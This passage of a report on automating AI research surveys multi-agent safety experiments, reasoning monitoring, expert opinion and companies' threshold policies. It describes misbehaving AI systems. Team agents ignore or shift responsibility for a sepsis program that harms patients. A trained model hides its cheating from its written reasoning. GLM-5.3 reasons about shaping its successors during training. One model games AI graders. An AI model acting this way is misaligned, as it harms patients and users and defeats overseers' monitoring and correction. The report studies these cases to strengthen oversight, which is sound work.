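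TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. It shows that letting the models choose would have changed which research went ahead, including in cases where experienced people had a clear preference. That counts against the idea that people affect only the pace, but it doesn't prove that the models' choices would have led to worse research. AI systems may choose better than people where results are easy to measure. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

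### Teams in which each agent leaves safety to the others

A company might hope to make up for unreliable AI checkers by using more of them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of AI agents looks after safety as well as a single agent does. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the job into eight parts, one for each programmer.

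In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that it should catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95 per cent target meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while the $1,000 budget covered treatment for only 14 people. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to give up. In the other task, they wrote a program that recommends news articles, and the articles that drew the most readers were mostly misinformation.

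Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times. The table shows how much safety changed when a team did the job instead of a single agent. Safety was measured as the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis task (percentage points) | News task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
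| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a company can't assume that more capable models will make safer teams, or that a model that behaves well alone will behave well in a team.

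Review didn't reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving every programmer a personal reviewer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole program. A group chat helped some of the more capable models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

The agents' records from the sepsis task suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data. They were also less likely to discover that it harmed patients and, when they did, less likely to try to fix it. Some ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have observed it in experiments where bystanders fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Averaged over the models, single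 agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs that matched on whether agents tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points.

This statistical association may not be causal, because agents that tested more may have differed in other ways too. The explanation is also weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

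Adding a reviewer can reduce the share of flaws caught. Suppose two reviewers would each catch half of all flaws if they worked alone. If each relies on the other and catches only a quarter, together they will catch about 44 per cent when their mistakes are unrelated, which is less than either would have caught alone. The same could happen when a person reviews code that an AI reviewer has already approved.

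In the most reliable remedy, the manager first wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole program. One of the eight programmers then became safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. With both measures, the sepsis teams returned to the level of single agents. On the news task, every model came within a few points of that level except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points below. The lead made agents more likely to test the program and fix the problems they found, while the document seems to have made their decisions more cautious.

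The remedy supports one part of the pace-only view, because an AI agent did a job that people might have thought only a person could do. But people had compared the teams with single agents, noticed that the teams did worse, and created the new role. A company that had only used teams would have had no comparison and might have assumed the lower safety score was the best its models could do.

The tasks were also small, with conflicting goals built in, and none involved AI systems building a successor. No people were on the teams, so the experiment can't show whether a human reviewer would have caught the problem. It does show that a large number of AI checkers is a poor measure of oversight unless at least one has the job of checking the whole result and the power to change it.

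### When written reasoning stops being informative

Reviewers often rely on a model's written reasoning to judge its work. In a small training run at Google, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

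| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about cheating in the reasoning | 61% less frequent |
| Features of the solutions that go along with cheating | 26% more frequent |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26 per cent rise is a fair guide to how often the model cheated, there were 126 cases by the end for every 100 at the start. Cases not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating less.

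In a comparable run in which the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. It is less clear whether the penalty also caused the extra cheating, because the quoted results don't include how much the model in the comparison run cheated. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

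The accident is the clearest sign that oversight can weaken even while people are involved. Google says people remain involved in the parts of AI research it is automating, but their involvement alone doesn't make a model's reasoning a reliable record of what it did. Google found the problem by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions. An AI checker could have made the same comparison, so the accident doesn't show that the checker has to be a person. It also shows a danger in selecting models by how clean their reasoning looks, because a self-improvement loop that did so would have kept this change as an improvement.

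The difficulty extends beyond one faulty training run. AISI reported in December 2026 that leading AI models are generally becoming harder to monitor.

AI graders may have a similar weakness. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but if it is right, replacing human judges with AI graders could raise a model's scores while making it less useful. A company would notice only if it kept asking users whether they got what they wanted.

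### A model that considers its successors

All of these checks become harder if a model takes them into account. In October 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research described a possible early sign of this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo Research warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

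Reinforcement learning trains a model by making rewarded behaviour more common. A model with a bad habit might avoid it during training because it predicts that training would remove the habit. The model would still earn rewards, and training would have nothing to correct. Reviewers would see good answers, but the habit could reappear once the model was in use. If that model also wrote training examples for the next one, it could pass the habit on.

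The observation doesn't show that any of this happened. The reasoning appeared only occasionally, it seemed to protect goals that the model took to be its developers' own, and nobody has shown that it changed a later model. Researchers also knew about it only because GLM-5.3 wrote it down, which a model might stop doing after an accident like Google's. The observation is at most suggestive evidence for the threshold view, because it gives a reason to think that faults could last from one generation to the next, but not that people would be better than AI systems at finding them.

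Researchers could look for such effects without relying on what a model writes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If it works for traits of this kind, a developer could test whether reasoning about future models helps a trait survive training. The developer could then change the pressure responsible before training the next model.

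## Expert opinion and the thresholds companies have adopted

No company has tried to run AI research without people, so predictions of what would happen depend partly on judgement. Researchers close to the work disagree, and AI companies have written safety policies without waiting for them to agree.

### What AI researchers say in interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and non-profits. The interviewers found them through papers on self-improvement, conference workshops and personal recommendations. They invited 182 people, and those who already thought the subject important were probably more likely to accept, so the counts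 describe only this group.

Seventeen participants expected roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up coding, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that this automation would amplify every other risk. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

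Two participants from leading companies disagreed about whether there is a threshold. One criticised the "all or nothing view", in which self-improvement doesn't exist today but somebody will one day get it working, and expected something much more gradual. The other believed that models reach a "bootstrapping level" when they can evaluate their own answers, after which human time would no longer limit progress. This differs from the threshold in the threshold view because it depends on a skill that models acquire, and people are mainly a source of delay. Someone can therefore expect a sharp change and still think that people only set the pace.

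Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI would easily produce ideas but struggle to tell good ones from bad. The TASTE results fit that view, since most models did no better than chance at choosing between research proposals.

Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through small improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a breakthrough could remove. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. The interviews took place just before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

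The study can't settle whether human involvement only sets the pace. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as a process that, past a certain point, sustains itself and "no longer requires human intervention". This definition ties acceleration to the absence of people, so the answers don't show whether participants thought one could happen without the other. In addition, one author coded the interviews alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions into the categories used in the study's charts.

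In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies how fast AI progress would be if a company replaced each employee with 30 AI copies. The copies would have the same skills and think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much labour. The researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and most thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. AI 2027's multiplier for a similar workforce is 25, but that includes a factor of 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher. Without that factor, it would be about 10, in the middle of the interviewees' range.

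Forethought contacted all five through its professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The scenario also assumes the third premise of the pace-only view, because the copies can do everything the employees could. One interviewee thought this highly unlikely, since real AI systems would probably be much better than people at some things and worse at others.

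### Why new data may not settle the disagreement

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a closed workshop on automated AI research with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that those with strong views formed two groups. One expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should prepare for one now.

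Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will resolve the disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. Suppose a company reports that AI writes nearly all of its code and that progress has doubled. One group would expect the trend to extend to the rest of the research, while the other would conclude that AI has finished the easy part and that the remaining work is about to become the bottleneck. Data on the remaining work would be more useful. If people also spent less and less time choosing experiments and interpreting results, and the results didn't get worse, the group expecting a bottleneck would find that harder to explain.

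Toner and colleagues want companies and governments to collect three kinds of evidence more systematically: measures of general AI capability, tests of specific research skills, and signs of automation inside companies. The third kind depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. Companies may also disclose less in future. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models that are best at AI research for internal use.

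The workshop participants discussed two separate risks of automating AI research. Automation could reduce people's ability to understand and control the research, which is the concern behind the threshold view. It could also leave people less time to respond to new capabilities, which matters even if the pace-only view is right. Toner and colleagues expect both risks to grow as more of the research is automated, so on their account people would lose much of their oversight before the research is fully automated.

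### Lambert's frictions and Clark's forecast

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models have begun to improve themselves but gives three reasons why he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

The first is that AI is good at improving a single measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other things.

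Extra agents also bring diminishing returns. A researcher may benefit greatly from running three or four agents at once, but only some people get more value from 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem soon, partly because similar models come up with similar solutions.

The last reason is that people decide who gets a company's computing power. Lambert thinks this friction is small but permanent, and doubts that a company would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of chips to experiment with entirely on their own.

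Evidence from later in 2026 only partly supports Lambert. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, which doesn't look linear, although a temporary spurt could produce the same figure. In TasteVal, a model chose experiments more efficiently than experts, but each task had a single score, and Lambert expects AI to do well on tasks like that. The third friction affects more than speed, because whoever controls the chips holds a veto.

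Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects much faster change, and puts the chance that AI will build its own successor without people by the end of 2028 at about 60 per cent. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such extrapolations assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which Lambert disputes.

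Recent forecasting errors favour those who expect faster progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That forecast was too low, but it was about how much AI helps people, so the error doesn't show how well AI would do without them.

Opinions about dates are also separate from opinions about what people contribute. Lambert expects top researchers to remain essential because of their intuition. This contradicts the third premise of the pace-only view, but his argument is almost entirely about speed. Clark thinks AI may soon be able to do without people, but he also warns of compounding misalignment, which is the main concern behind the threshold view.

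### Defining full automation by a number

A forecast like Clark's needs a definition of "without people". A post from Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, proposes counting the leading AI company's research as fully automated if firing all its technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 per cent. The post calls the 25 per cent threshold arbitrary and describes three other milestones on the same scale.

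| Milestone | What would happen if people left |
|---|---|
| Before adequacy | Progress would stop |
| Adequacy | AI would keep making some progress alone, perhaps very slowly |
| Parity | Progress would slow, but by less than if the AI systems left |
| Full automation | Progress would slow by less than 25% |
| Supremacy | Progress would speed up |

By this measure, every major sector of the economy is still in the first row. Farms use far more machinery than they did a thousand years ago, but if nobody did farm work, the tractors would stand idle and the harvest would fall by 100 per cent. Without the machines, it would probably fall by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines are complements. A large contribution from machines is therefore not evidence that they can work alone, and neither is Claude's share of Anthropic's code.

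The post put AI research in the first row too, though with some doubt. It predicted that if AI agents replaced all the researchers, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. It expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. Nobody is likely to notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely do it.

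The 25 per cent test measures how a company organises its work as well as how good its AI is. Suppose AI would take three times as long as people to do the steps that people still handle. If those steps take up 10 days of a 100-day project, removing people extends the project to 120 days, so progress slows by 17 per cent and the company passes. If they take up 50 days, removing people extends the project to 200 days even though the AI is the same, so progress slows by half and the company fails.

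The length of the trial also matters. Agents that work well for three weeks and then get stuck would pass a two-week test. Faults passed from one model to its successors might show up only after several generations, and some might never affect a benchmark. A company could therefore pass the test even if its staff had been catching serious flaws, so passing can show only that people are no longer needed for speed.

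### What triggers each company's policy

Several AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for AI's role in AI research that are meant to trigger extra precautions. Some thresholds depend on the rate of progress, and others on how much AI can do by itself.

Cotra describes the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026. It has two conditions:

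1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The cause is plausibly AI's automation of research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use both kinds of trigger. The table lists OpenAI's "Critical" level from the April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's two levels from the September 2025 version.

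| Company | Rate of progress | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Not part of this threshold |
| OpenAI | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | An AI research scientist that surpasses people |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

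OpenAI treats either condition as a sign of fully automated research. It also has a lower level, "High", for a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind assesses its two levels separately. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. It estimates a roughly 30 per cent chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027.

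A doubling of progress would meet Anthropic's first condition but fall far short of OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up. Even a fivefold speed-up might not require full automation. In AI 2027, progress in algorithms becomes five times as fast when AI takes over coding, while people still choose and interpret the experiments.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends partly on how one reads the conditions. METR's central guesses imply that overall progress is twice as fast as before, but that AI alone makes it only about 1.7 times as fast. By those estimates, Anthropic has crossed the threshold if overall progress has to double with AI as the main cause, but not if AI has to double progress by itself. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed it. In its filing to go public, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

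The baseline is uncertain too. If AI had already made research 10 per cent faster in the earlier period that METR used for comparison, doubling that period's pace would make progress 2.2 times as fast as without AI. But Brinsa reports that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

Companies also judge their own compliance and can rewrite their policies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a company to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The company would probably also treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hadn't. The written threshold would then matter less than the judgement of the people applying it.

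Some researchers Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that any fixed threshold would work. One argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the risk people care about. A benchmark score is easy to check but may mean little, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry but is hard to measure. Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Outsiders could then draw their own conclusions without first agreeing on a threshold.

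### METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews show how much the choice of trigger matters in practice. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because Opus 4.6 had passed most of the available tests of autonomy.

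Besides criticising the survey, METR objected in May 2026 that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Even if every employee had correctly answered that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher, the model might still have made existing researchers much faster. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed that the risk was very low because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

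In June, METR (2026) evaluated a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and a more open-ended research task. Mythos 5 solved some problems that no public model METR had tested could solve. On the open-ended task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The tests were too easy to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, so METR also relied on earlier trends and some information from Anthropic.

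METR's second review, published in November, covered Anthropic's August report and the models the company had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic privately estimated the speed-up from AI at just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low. But according to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

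So the result was a fairly clear no on a test of autonomy in June, and a possible yes on a measure of speed for models that existed five weeks later. The models may have improved in between, but the two results are compatible even if they didn't, because an AI system can double the speed of a research team without being able to replace it.

The second review also shows that a verdict on speed can come late, since METR published it almost four months after the date it covered. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it made more than seven months' worth of progress at the earlier pace in that time. METR's alternative analyses of the benchmark scores also varied too widely to show whether the pace had more or less than doubled. Anthropic's policy partly allows for these problems by counting expected as well as observed progress.

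### What each kind of trigger misses

If the threshold view is right, a trigger based on the rate of progress can miss the most important change. Suppose people spend two days of a 100-day project deciding whether the result should go into the next model. If the company gives that decision to AI, the project becomes only about 2 per cent faster, which is far too little to reach a trigger set at double speed. But people may have used those two days to catch flaws that every other check missed. If inherited flaws later slow the research, the company moves even further from the trigger as its problem gets worse. A chip shortage could also hide the change by keeping progress slow after AI has taken over every decision.

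If the pace-only view is right, an autonomy trigger has the opposite weakness, because nearly all of the change happens before full automation sets it off. In the Amdahl's law example, 99 per cent automation had already raised the speed to 50 times the original, and full automation only doubled that. Governments could find new capabilities arriving much faster than they can respond while the company truthfully reports that people are still involved.

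The wording of an autonomy trigger also matters. If the trigger depends on whether people take part, a company can avoid setting it off by keeping a reviewer who approves everything. Google DeepMind's trigger avoids this problem because it depends on what AI can do, regardless of whether people take part. But it doesn't cover a company that gives AI systems control before they can do the job. That company's AI might not reach any of the capability levels in the table, yet on the threshold view the company is in more danger than one that waits until its AI is capable.

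OpenAI and Google DeepMind use both kinds of trigger, which covers fast progress with people involved and AI that can replace those people. Neither trigger covers a company whose progress is moderately fast and whose AI is moderately capable, but whose checks have become worse without anyone noticing. A policy could address this by requiring the company to regularly plant faults in its own research and to stop developing its models further if its checks catch too few of them. This rule would have the same weakness as other concrete red lines, because planted faults may be easier to find than the ones that matter.
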